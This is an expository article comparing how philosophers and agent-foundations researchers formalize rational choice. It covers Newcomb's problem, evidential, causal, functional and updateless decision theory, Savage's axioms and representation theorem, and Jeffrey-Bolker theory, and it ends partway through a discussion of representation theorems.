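# Standards of formal rigor in philosophical decision theory and in agent-foundations mathematics

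## Two traditions in the theory of rational choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be certain what its choice will bring about. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, and in most examples it is a person. Psychologists and some economists study how people actually choose, while philosophers mostly study how people ought to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the normative theory concerns how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together, and sets aside what she should want and which beliefs are reasonable.

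Two groups now work on that question with mathematics, and they mostly publish in different places. Philosophers write for academic journals and university presses. The PhilPapers bibliography *Causal Decision Theory*, for example, lists papers by Arif Ahmed in *Erkenntnis* and the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. The philosophers' mathematics goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 derived a rule of choice from axioms about preference. Philosophers use it to measure belief and desire, and to justify a norm. In *Decision Theory*, Joyce (2005) describes the aim as working out when someone's beliefs and desires make an action rational.

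The other group works in agent foundations, a line of mathematical research on what it means for a program to reason and choose well. The research began largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and much of it first appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. The field is still small. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people in March 2026, the third in its series, and listed decision theory first among the topics.

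Agent-foundations researchers want mathematics they can use to design AI systems. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and to a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must return another string. Dai asks how it should choose that string. "Run S" doesn't answer the question, because Dai wants to know what S should be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, offers working mathematicians a similar motive: they could help design AI systems that people can understand and steer, and that cooperate with people and with one another.

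Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both at MIRI, submitted a paper on their theory to a philosophy journal, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz reports that he recommended major revisions and that the editors then rejected the paper. He explains that journals in the field want a significant point, clear writing, correct placement in the existing literature and coherent arguments, and he judges that the paper had only the first. These are ordinary scholarly standards, but several of his detailed complaints were about the mathematics, and agent-foundations researchers also have mathematical complaints about philosophers. Each group holds that the other's theories are underspecified, meaning that the theories as written do not determine what they recommend in a case they are meant to cover.

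### The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem consists of acts, states, outcomes, credences and utilities. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk has two acts, taking it and leaving it, which she directly controls. The states are the features of the world that she does not control and is unsure about, in this case rain and no rain. An act and a state together determine an outcome, such as a miserable wet walk. Her credence in a state is her degree of belief in it, which theorists represent as a probability. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much she wants it.

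| | No rain (credence 0.7) | Rain (credence 0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | Very comfortable walk: 10 | Miserable wet walk: 0 | 7 |
| Take the umbrella | Comfortable walk: 8 | Comfortable walk: 8 | 8 |

The 10 and the 0 are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a thermometer, but once they are in place the 8 is not. It means that she would be indifferent between a comfortable walk with the umbrella and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and a 0.2 chance of the worst. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by her credences:

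EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ) · u(A, Sᵢ)

Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has an expected utility of 8, so she should take it. If her credence in rain were below 0.2, she should leave it at home.

This calculation uses the same credences in both rows, which is harmless because umbrellas don't affect the weather. In an example from Joyce, doing this leads to the wrong choice. A man at a party likes to drink but has to drive home, and he takes "accident" and "no accident" as his states. Drinking gives him −100 with an accident and 1 without; staying sober gives him −101 and 0. Drinking is better by one unit in each state, so it dominates staying sober, meaning that it is at least as good in every state and better in some. But drinking is plainly the wrong choice, because it makes an accident more likely. The weights in each row should be the probabilities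 of the states *if he performs that act*. A theory therefore needs a supposition rule, which specifies how credences shift when the agent supposes an act. Almost any sensible rule works in this example. Drinking is both evidence of a coming accident and a cause of accidents, so rules based on evidence and rules based on causation both favor staying sober.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's choice is evidence of something it does not cause. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who thought of it. The figures used throughout are those in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017).

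An agent faces two boxes. The clear box contains $1,000, and the opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing, and nothing she does now can change what is inside. The agent knows all of this and cares only about money, so dollars can serve as utilities.

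| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If 99 people in 100 took both boxes, a predictor could be right 99% of the time by always forecasting two-boxing, without any insight into individual people. The problem therefore requires 99% accuracy for each choice separately, so that the opaque box is full for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers. Yudkowsky and Soares build this into their model by making the predictor's accuracy independent of the act.

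Two-boxing dominates, since it pays $1,000 more in each column. Yet the agent's own choice is strong evidence about which column she is in. Nozick presented the case as a conflict between dominance and the maximization of expected utility, two principles that most people had accepted together. The story does not specify how the predictor makes its prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares allow it to use a mental model of the agent, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and for some theories the method matters.

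Four theories of choice will have to deal with the case.

- According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news, using ordinary conditional probability.
- According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act that she expects to bring about the best results.
- According to functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if selecting the output of the mathematical function that her decision process computes.
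- According to updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should choose the policy, a map from observations to acts, with the highest expected utility by her prior, the credences she had before observing anything.

Philosophers developed EDT and CDT, and agent-foundations researchers developed FDT and UDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's presentation, EDT, CDT and FDT share one formula for expected utility and differ only in the supposition rule. UDT also changes what the agent evaluates, from acts to policies. Suppose the walker will hear a forecast of either rain or sun before she leaves. She then has two acts but four policies, including "take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it" and "take it regardless". *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes a version in which the algorithm computes the expected utility of every policy before it receives any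 input. It keeps the best policy and, when the input arrives, looks up the act that the policy assigns to it.

### Formal systems, proofs and algorithms

Agent-foundations researchers rely on some ideas from logic that philosophers don't use in their decision tables. A formal system consists of a precise grammar for writing sentences, a set of starting sentences called axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule.

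The system that matters most here is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. PA has a symbol for zero and a symbol S for "the next number after", so that 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two of its axioms define addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 then runs as follows:

1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), by the second axiom for addition.
2. S0 + 0 = S0, by the first.
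3. S0 + S0 = SS0, putting line 2 into line 1.

Checking such a list takes no insight, so a machine can do it. A machine can also search for a proof of a given sentence by a crude method, writing out every possible string of symbols in order of length and checking each one. If the sentence has no proof, the search never ends unless the programmer sets a limit on length. Levine adds that a number can encode a proof, so PA, which is officially about numbers, has sentences that amount to "there is a proof of such-and-such". Much of the later mathematics depends on this fact.

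An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a person or machine can carry out without judgment, such as the schoolroom method for adding long numbers. A program is an algorithm written in a language that a computer can run. Different programs can compute the same function, meaning that they give the same output for every input. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, and no signal passes between them, but if both work, both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048. According to functional decision theory (FDT), an agent and a good predictor are related in the same way.

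### Judging an act and choosing a procedure

A criterion of rightness is a standard for judging acts, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing them. An act can meet the criterion even if the agent did not use it to decide. Suppose that taking an umbrella maximizes expected utility whenever a walker's credence in rain is above 0.2. A walker who takes hers every day out of habit meets the criterion on those days without calculating anything. A walker who first spends an hour refining her credences is worse off, because she loses an hour of her afternoon.

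Joyce says explicitly that expected utility is a criterion for assessing what people's decision procedures produce, and that a rational person need not even have the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* likewise describes CDT as a claim about how to evaluate an act given the agent's circumstances, including any that result from her past mistakes. Dai's question about what S should be concerns procedures. Schwarz also separates criteria from procedures. An engineer who wants to build an agent that gains the most utility over its lifetime has to consider how others will treat an agent of that design. If someone wants to punish agents that run a certain rule, a wise engineer will not install it, but that choice is not evidence about whether the acts it picks are rational.

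The two groups probably differ in part because they are answering different questions, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares propose FDT both as something a machine could follow and as the normative principle for action, so they mean it to compete with CDT as a criterion.

### Three things rigor can mean

When someone complains that a theory of choice is not rigorous, the complaint may rest on any of three demands.

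One standard of rigor in philosophical decision theory is that the rule "maximize expected utility" should be derived from simpler constraints on preference, called axioms. One such axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A representation theorem proves that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* ranks such theorems as the most compelling arguments for the rule. As Joyce lays out the argument, the theorist must also argue that the axioms are requirements of rationality, which no proof can establish.

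Another standard is explicit definition. A theory meets it if two competent readers, given the same case, would put the same numbers into the formula. They would do so in the umbrella case, but in the drinker case they would first have to agree on what "if he drinks" means. Most of the difficulty in Newcomb's problem is agreeing on how to read the same kind of conditional.

An agent-foundations researcher who makes the last demand, for computation, wants a program that takes a description of the problem and returns an act, with no step that depends on the judgment of the person running it.

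Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this division when they observe that a single equation for EDT can be read in three ways: as a constraint on the agent's suppositions, of the kind that goes with a representation theorem; as advice about what information she needs and how to construct her hypotheticals; or as an algorithm. They add that the equation does not specify where her initial probabilities come from, so even on the algorithmic reading somebody has to supply them.

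Meeting one of these demands does not guarantee meeting the others. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The rule is explicit and easy to program, but nobody could derive it from a plausible axiom. Given "take both boxes" and "take one box", it selects the former regardless of the payoffs. A rule can also be explicit without being computable. An example is "Take the umbrella exactly when a given program would eventually stop running", since Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can settle that question for every program. And a theorem about preferences can be correctly proved while leaving open which acts and states a real chooser ought to include in a decision table.

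Newcomb's problem is a useful test here because it is stated as a story. Someone has to translate the story into a table, a probability distribution or code before any formalism yields an act, and the answer can depend on the translation. The account of each formalism below therefore ends with a list of what had to be supplied from outside the formalism to solve Newcomb's problem.

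## Savage's axioms and the theorem they yield

Savage's theorem is the best-known derivation of "maximize expected utility" from axioms on preference. The umbrella calculation started from the walker's credences and utilities and arrived at a choice. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, starts instead from a person's preferences among acts. He proves that if they obey seven axioms, a set of credences and a scale of utilities will reproduce them all. Savage derived probabilities and utilities together, a result that *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) traces to two earlier ones. Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had derived probabilities from betting behavior by taking the value of money for granted, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived utilities by taking probabilities for granted.

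### States, consequences and acts

For Savage, a state is a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", an event is a set of states, and a consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. His example is a cook who finds five good eggs already broken into a bowl and a sixth egg, which may be rotten, beside it.

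| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

The scheme can accommodate further uncertainty and later choices. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, the states include that uncertainty too, which makes four states. If a ruined omelet would force a further choice, the acts become plans, such as "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Savage therefore treats the choice of a whole policy as one decision, as updateless decision theory later did.

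The person's preferences must cover every function from states to consequences, not only the acts she can perform. With two states and six consequences, there are 6² = 36 such functions, and the cook can perform three of them. One of the other 33 yields a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten.

### The seven axioms

Savage numbers his axioms P1 to P7. In plain words:

- P1: She can rank any two acts, ties allowed, and her ranking is transitive.
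- P2: If two acts have the same consequences throughout some event, what those consequences are makes no difference to her preference between the acts.
- P3: Learning that an event obtains does not change her ranking of consequences, unless she regards the event as virtually impossible.
- P4: Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: She prefers some consequence to some other.
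- P6: If she prefers one act to another, then for any consequence she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so minor that putting that consequence there, in either act, leaves her preference as it was.
- P7: If she likes every consequence that act g might yield at least as much as act f taken whole, she likes g at least as much as f. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least", and within any event.

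Savage calls the idea behind P2 the sure-thing principle. He introduces it with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican won the next election, would also buy it if the Democrat won, and so decides to buy. Pawitan and Lee point out that this example involves only two acts and illustrates dominance, whereas P2 compares four acts. They illustrate P2 with a three-horse race instead.

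| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Bets f and g pay the same as each other if C wins, and so do f′ and g′. If A or B wins, f′ pays what f pays and g′ pays what g pays. A bettor who prefers g to f must therefore prefer g′ to f′.

P2 seems hard to deny, but many people violate it in a case that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. A player draws one of 100 lottery tickets.

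| Bet | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| II | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| III | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| IV | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Most people prefer I to II, because I makes them rich for certain, and prefer IV to III. But tickets 12–100 pay the same in I as in II, and the same in III as in IV. Ignoring those tickets, I is identical to III and II is identical to IV. Savage at first had the same preferences as most people, but he then switched to preferring III to IV and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Pawitan and Lee reply that P2 requires only that the two preferences match, so he could equally have given up his preference for I.

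Savage himself raises an obvious counterexample to P3. Someone packing for a picnic prefers a bathing suit to a tennis racket, but would reverse that preference on learning that the picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage answers that owning a bathing suit is not properly a consequence. The consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. He thinks the ranking of consequences described this fully will not depend on where the picnic is held.

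Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that P3 follows from the other axioms, after hundreds of researchers had studied and taught this system. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) then showed that none of the remaining six is redundant. Hartmann's three-page note misstated P5 and P6, but the result stands because its proof uses neither axiom. Frahm and Hartmann (2023) gave the correct versions in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 Is Redundant"*.

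### The theorem

Molnar (2017), in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, gives a compact statement. Let S be the set of states and X the set of consequences, and suppose that a preference relation ≻ over all functions from S to X satisfies P1 to P7. Then there is a unique finitely additive probability measure P on the subsets of S that ranks events as her bets do, and there is a bounded function u from X to the real numbers such that, for all acts f and g,

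f ≻ g if and only if ∫ u(f(s)) dP(s) > ∫ u(g(s)) dP(s).

For an act with finitely many consequences, the integral is the same sum as in the umbrella table. The utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation, so au + b, with a greater than zero, represents the same preferences as u. The probabilities cannot be rescaled in this way.

"Finitely additive" means that for any finite number of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Most mathematicians also require this for infinite sequences of such events. Savage did not, because he knew of no argument that violating the stronger condition is unreasonable.

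### How the proof works

The first stage turns preferences into comparisons of probability. Savage imagines a man about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. Someone asks him to pick an egg, offers him a dollar if it is good, and promises to replace both eggs with good ones in any case. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good. P4 ensures that he would make the same choice for a penny. P2 ensures that a comparison between two events is not reversed by adding to both a further event that overlaps neither.

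An ordering of events can obey all the rules for comparative probability and still fit no numerical probability. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found such an ordering in 1959 using only five states, as Gaifman and Liu (2017) recall in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*. P6 excludes such orderings by requiring a rich supply of states. Savage defends P6 with the example of a coin. If someone thinks C more probable than B, she could choose a coin and a number of tosses such that she would still think C more probable than "B, or this exact sequence of heads and tails", whichever sequence that is. She need not think the coin fair.

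With so many small events available, Savage can divide the states into n pieces that are nearly equal, in the sense that no r of them together are more probable than any r + 1. The pieces then work like marks on a ruler. To measure an event B, let k be the largest number of pieces that together are no more probable than B. Savage proves that

(k − 1)/n ≤ P(B) ≤ (k + 2)/n.

A thousand pieces fix P(B) to within 0.003, and as n grows the bounds close on a single number.

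Utility is defined last, using von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which also gave the comfortable walk its utility of 8. The method assigns utility 0 to a bad consequence and 1 to a good one. If the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a bet that yields the good consequence if event B occurs and the bad one otherwise, then u(x) = P(B). She can replace each consequence of an act with an equivalent bet, and P2 ensures that she remains indifferent. The act is then equivalent to a single bet on the good consequence, and the probability of winning that bet is the act's expected utility. In the umbrella case, taking the umbrella is equivalent to a 0.8 chance of the best outcome, and leaving it is equivalent to a 0.7 chance. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

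### Constant acts, and a repair

"x for certain" is a constant act, one that yields x in every state. Savage does not list the existence of such acts among his axioms, but Gaifman and Liu show that his proof depends on it, and they think the assumption is hard to accept. For example, a traveler might arrive by plane at a certain hour if her flight leaves as usual. The constant act gives her that same arrival even in states where the airline has cancelled the flight, and she must rank this impossible act alongside her real options. Savage's defense of P3 makes the problem worse, because the more fully he describes a consequence, the fewer states it can occur in. A refreshing swim, for instance, cannot occur in a state where the picnic is far from water.

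*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, extends the complaint to the whole space of acts, which includes one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Its principle is that a theory should not force an agent to rank what she is certain cannot happen. Molnar considers the assumption harmless because a theorist can add such options without changing any of the agent's existing preferences. That shows the additions are consistent with her preferences, but it gives no reason to think she has the extra preferences from which the proof derives her utilities.

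Gaifman and Liu's repair needs only two constant acts, provided the cook is not indifferent between them. Suppose she could go hungry (utility 0) or eat at a restaurant (utility 1) whatever the state of the egg, and her credence that the egg is good is 0.8. To find the utility of a six-egg omelet, the method uses a plan that yields the omelet if the egg is good and hunger if it is rotten, so no act has to yield a good omelet from a rotten egg. It compares this plan with one that yields a restaurant meal on some event within "the egg is good", such as "the egg is good and the coin lands a certain way", and hunger otherwise. If she is indifferent between the two plans when that event has probability 0.6, the omelet's utility is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

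The repaired theorem covers only acts with finitely many consequences. Gaifman and Liu argue that a theory of personal decision needs only such acts, which seems right for any choice a person will actually face. They also remove Savage's technical assumption that the union of any infinite sequence of events is an event. The person must still rank hybrid acts, which match one act if a given event occurs and another if it does not.

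### State-independent utility

Savage's uniqueness claim has a gap that this repair does not touch. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, grants that the claim is correct as stated, but it assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Without that assumption, the same preferences fit other credences. For any probabilities q that are positive in every state,

Σ p(sᵢ) · u(f(sᵢ)) = Σ q(sᵢ) · [p(sᵢ)/q(sᵢ)] · u(f(sᵢ)).

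The walker had credence 0.3 in rain. An observer could instead assign her credence 0.5 and multiply all her utilities in rain by 0.6 and those in dry weather by 1.4. Leaving the umbrella still has an expected utility of 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 0 = 7, and taking it 0.5 × 11.2 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 8. Both descriptions imply the same choices in every bet on the weather. P3 and P4 exclude some kinds of state-dependent utility but not this one, so the theorem identifies her credences only if we also assume that her utilities do not vary with the state.

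### Small worlds

Savage thought that nobody could apply his theory to everything at once. Taken to its limit, the proverb "Look before you leap" means choosing one policy now for the rest of one's life, after comparing every policy in every possible state of the universe (the "grand world"). Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" and adds that nobody can plan even a picnic that way. People work with small worlds, which ignore most distinctions. For example, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of a world with one egg, but it covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of a world with a dozen, because each of the other eleven eggs may be good or rotten.

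Savage says that picking a small world is a matter of judgment and experience, and that he cannot formulate criteria for it. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, objects that modern Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty by probabilities, act as though Savage's theory were always the rational way to choose.

Savage's person is also idealized in that she cannot be uncertain about any mathematical statement that a proof could settle. She already knows the ten-thousandth digit of π and the output of any program that she could in principle run to the end.

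### Newcomb's problem in two tables

If the states are the predictor's two possible forecasts, two-boxing dominates one-boxing. Savage uses P1, P2 and P3 to prove that an agent must prefer an act whose consequences are better in every state. Anyone who obeys the axioms and prefers more money to less therefore takes both boxes, whatever her credences. If her credence in a forecast of one-boxing is x, the expected payoff is $1,000,000x for one-boxing and $1,000,000x + $1,000 for two-boxing.

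But the states could also be "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong".

| | Predictor right (0.99) | Predictor wrong (0.01) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Now neither act dominates, and one-boxing is better whenever her credence that the predictor is right exceeds 0.5005.

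Both tables fit Savage's definitions, because in each the state and the act together settle what she receives. P1 to P7 do not determine which table to use, since they apply only once someone has fixed the set of states. Savage's advice that the larger of two worlds does no harm fails here, because a world that specified both the forecast and its accuracy would also specify her choice. The state "forecast one-boxing, and right" is true only if she takes one box, so two-boxing has no sensible entry in that state.

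The missing condition is that the states must be independent of the act. Molnar lists it as a background assumption, saying that the person's decision does not alter the state of the world. Independence can be read causally or evidentially, and the two readings give opposite answers.

On the causal reading, her act must not influence which state obtains. The possible forecasts can serve as states, because the predictor has already made one. The predictor's being right or wrong cannot, because that depends on her act. If the forecast was one-boxing, she makes it right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. With the forecasts as states, she should take both boxes. Causal decision theorists make "influence" precise in several ways.

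On the evidential reading, each state must have the same probability whichever act she performs. Whether the predictor is right meets this condition, because the probability that it is right is 0.99 for both acts. The predictor's forecasts do not meet it, because a forecast of one-boxing has probability 0.99 if she one-boxes and 0.01 if she two-boxes. The states should therefore be defined by the predictor's accuracy, and with those states she should take one box.

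Neither condition can be stated in Savage's language. His acts are functions, not events, so they have no probabilities, and nothing can be more or less probable given one of them. At most, a violation of the axioms can indicate a mismatch. Baccelli discusses managers whose effort changes the probability of their company's profits, and notes that preferences based on such act-dependent probabilities violate Savage's axioms. A one-boxer's preferences also violate them when the states are the forecasts. A two-boxer will conclude that the one-boxer is irrational, and the one-boxer will reply that the forecasts were the wrong states to use. As in Allais's lottery, the axioms do not settle which of them is right.

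To get an answer to Newcomb's problem from Savage's theory, someone has to supply:

- a set of states, and a condition of independence that admits it and excludes its rival, which decides the answer;
- preferences among acts that nobody can perform, such as one that pays $1,000,000 when the opaque box is empty;
- many more states than two, for instance the results of a long run of coin tosses, so that P6 can hold;
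- if the states are "right" and "wrong", a credence of 0.99 that the predictor is right and a utility scale in dollars, whereas with the forecasts as states it is enough that she prefers more money to less.

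## Jeffrey's theory and what a representation theorem establishes

Savage had no way to express how probable a state is given an act. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed that limit in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. The walker therefore has a credence in each of "I take the umbrella", "it rains" and "I get wet", and can prefer any one of them to any other.

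### The value of a proposition

In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, applies the idea to one of Savage's consequences, a refreshing swim with friends, in which the swimmer might get cramp. Suppose she has credence 0.45 that she will swim without cramp, which she values at 8, and credence 0.05 that she will swim and get cramp, which she values at −10. The value of swimming is then (0.45 × 8 − 0.05 × 10)/0.5 = 6.2. Dividing by 0.5, her credence that she will swim at all, restricts the average to the cases in which she does. Jeffrey's value therefore measures how welcome the news that she will swim would be. Schwarz points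 out in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that this value changes with her beliefs, so swimming becomes more desirable if she learns that cramp is less likely than she thought.

Cramp might lead to drowning or pass harmlessly, so the value of "I swim and get cramp" is itself an average over those possibilities. Savage gives each consequence a utility of its own and averages only to find the utility of acts. Broome grants that we can often distinguish consequences from acts well enough in practice, but he takes seriously the objection that nobody can do so in principle, since the value of anything depends on what it might lead to.

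Jeffrey also avoids the impossible acts that Savage's proof needs, such as one that makes tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. He instead combines propositions with "or", and each keeps the probability it already had. According to Broome, Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory.

### Bolker's conditions

The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms and the representation theorem in 1966 and 1967. In Broome's presentation, the conditions are as follows:

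- Algebra: The propositions form a complete, atomless Boolean algebra. "Boolean" means that if X and Y are in the collection, so are "not X" and "X or Y". "Complete" means that it also contains the disjunction of any set of incompatible members, however large. "Atomless" means that every proposition except the contradiction divides into more specific ones.
- Ordering: She can rank any two propositions, ties allowed, and her ranking is transitive. The contradiction has no place in it.
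- Averaging: If X and Y are incompatible and she prefers X to Y, then "X or Y" ranks strictly between them. If she is indifferent between X and Y, she is indifferent between each of them and "X or Y".
- Impartiality: A certain test of whether two propositions are equally probable gives the same result however she runs it.
- Continuity: If a sequence of propositions, each implied by the one before, has X as its limit, then whatever ranks strictly above or below X also ranks above or below all the late members of the sequence. The same holds when each member implies the one before.

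Impartiality relies on a test of whether she considers two propositions equally probable. Suppose X, Y and Z are mutually incompatible, and she values X and Y at 0 and Z at 10. Her credence in Z is 0.2. If her credence in X is also 0.2, "X or Z" is worth 2/0.4 = 5. If her credence in Y is 0.3, "Y or Z" is worth 2/0.5 = 4, which is lower because the more probable Y has more weight in the average. If she were indifferent between the two disjunctions, X and Y would be equally probable for her. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result for any third proposition incompatible with X and Y, as long as she doesn't value it at 0 too.

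Broome admits that this explanation is unsatisfactory, because the test makes sense only to someone who already thinks of value as a weighted average, which is what the axioms should establish. He adds that Savage's P4 has the same defect. In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk honoring Jeffrey and named after his book, Bolker (1998) compared impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and, more bluntly than Broome, called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". Jeffrey's theory dispenses with gambles as objects of preference, but if Bolker is right, one of its axioms still serves some of the same purposes.

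Bolker proved that if a person's preferences meet these conditions, there is a probability measure P and a second measure N, which may take negative values, such that she prefers X to Y if and only if N(X)/P(X) > N(Y)/P(Y). The ratio N/P is the value V, so N is credence times value. Every proposition in the ranking has a probability above zero, because if Y had probability zero, "X or Y" would be worth as much as X, which the averaging condition rules out whenever she prefers X to Y.

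### One set of preferences, many probabilities

Savage's theorem yields a single probability measure, but Bolker's usually does not. For example, if A and not-A each have probability 1/2 and have values 1 and −1 respectively, a second assignment of probabilities and values fits the same preferences.

| | Credence | Value | Credence × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first description | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
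| Not-A, first description | 1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| A, second description | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Not-A, second description | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |

In both descriptions "A or not-A" is worth 0 and lies between the other two. Matching a ranking of three propositions is easy, but the second description can be extended to match her ranking of every proposition in the algebra. The method is to multiply her credence in each proposition X by 1 + V(X)/2, where V(X) is the value of X in the first description, and to divide that value by the same number. This works only if every proposition has a value above −2. The new value, V/(1 + V/2), then increases with the old one, so the ranking stays the same.

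The general transformation is

N′ = aN + bP, P′ = cN + dP, V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d),

where ad − bc > 0, the new probabilities are positive everywhere, and "A or not-A" still has probability 1. The example uses a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1. With c = 0 the probabilities stay put, and only the unit and zero point of the value scale change, as in Savage's theory.

The agent-foundations researcher Abram Demski illustrates this in *Probability is real and value is complex*, a LessWrong post that develops an idea of Scott Garrabrant's. He draws each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal component is the proposition's probability and whose vertical component is that probability times the proposition's value. When X and Y are incompatible, the arrow for "X or Y" is the sum of their arrows. A greater slope means a better proposition. Tilting or stretching the whole picture without reflecting it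 keeps the slopes in the same order, and so preserves the preferences, provided that every arrow still points to the right.

Demski's example has two equally probable worlds and two paths. In Left World the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1; in Right World the left path is worth −0.5 and the right path 0.5. Before any rotation, the traveler's choice of path is no evidence about which world she is in. After a 30-degree rotation, Right World is about 75% probable given that she takes the left path, yet she still prefers to go left. So on the evidential reading, whether the states are independent of her acts can depend on which of several equally good descriptions of her preferences an observer picks.

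Probability becomes unique when the values have neither an upper nor a lower bound. If c is positive, cV + d turns negative for bad enough propositions, and if c is negative it does so for good enough ones, so c must be 0. Savage's utilities, by contrast, are always bounded. Broome doubts that anyone has explained in intuitive terms what makes preferences unbounded in this sense. Having no best or worst proposition is necessary but not sufficient, since some bounded preferences have neither. The other way to get a unique probability is to start with more than preferences. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, adds a ranking of propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are.

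### From "can be described as" to "has"

Even if uniqueness holds, Savage's and Bolker's theorems each establish only that a person who obeys the axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. Neither theorem establishes that she has the credences and utilities in that description, or the separate claim that she ought to maximize expected utility.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, use Sherlock Holmes to show that the credences and utilities a representation theorem assigns can differ from the agent's actual ones. Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty while leaving his preferences unchanged. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and is confident that a certain plan would do so, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. His preferences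 still obey the axioms, so the theorem assigns him his old credences and utilities instead of the ones he now shares with Moriarty.

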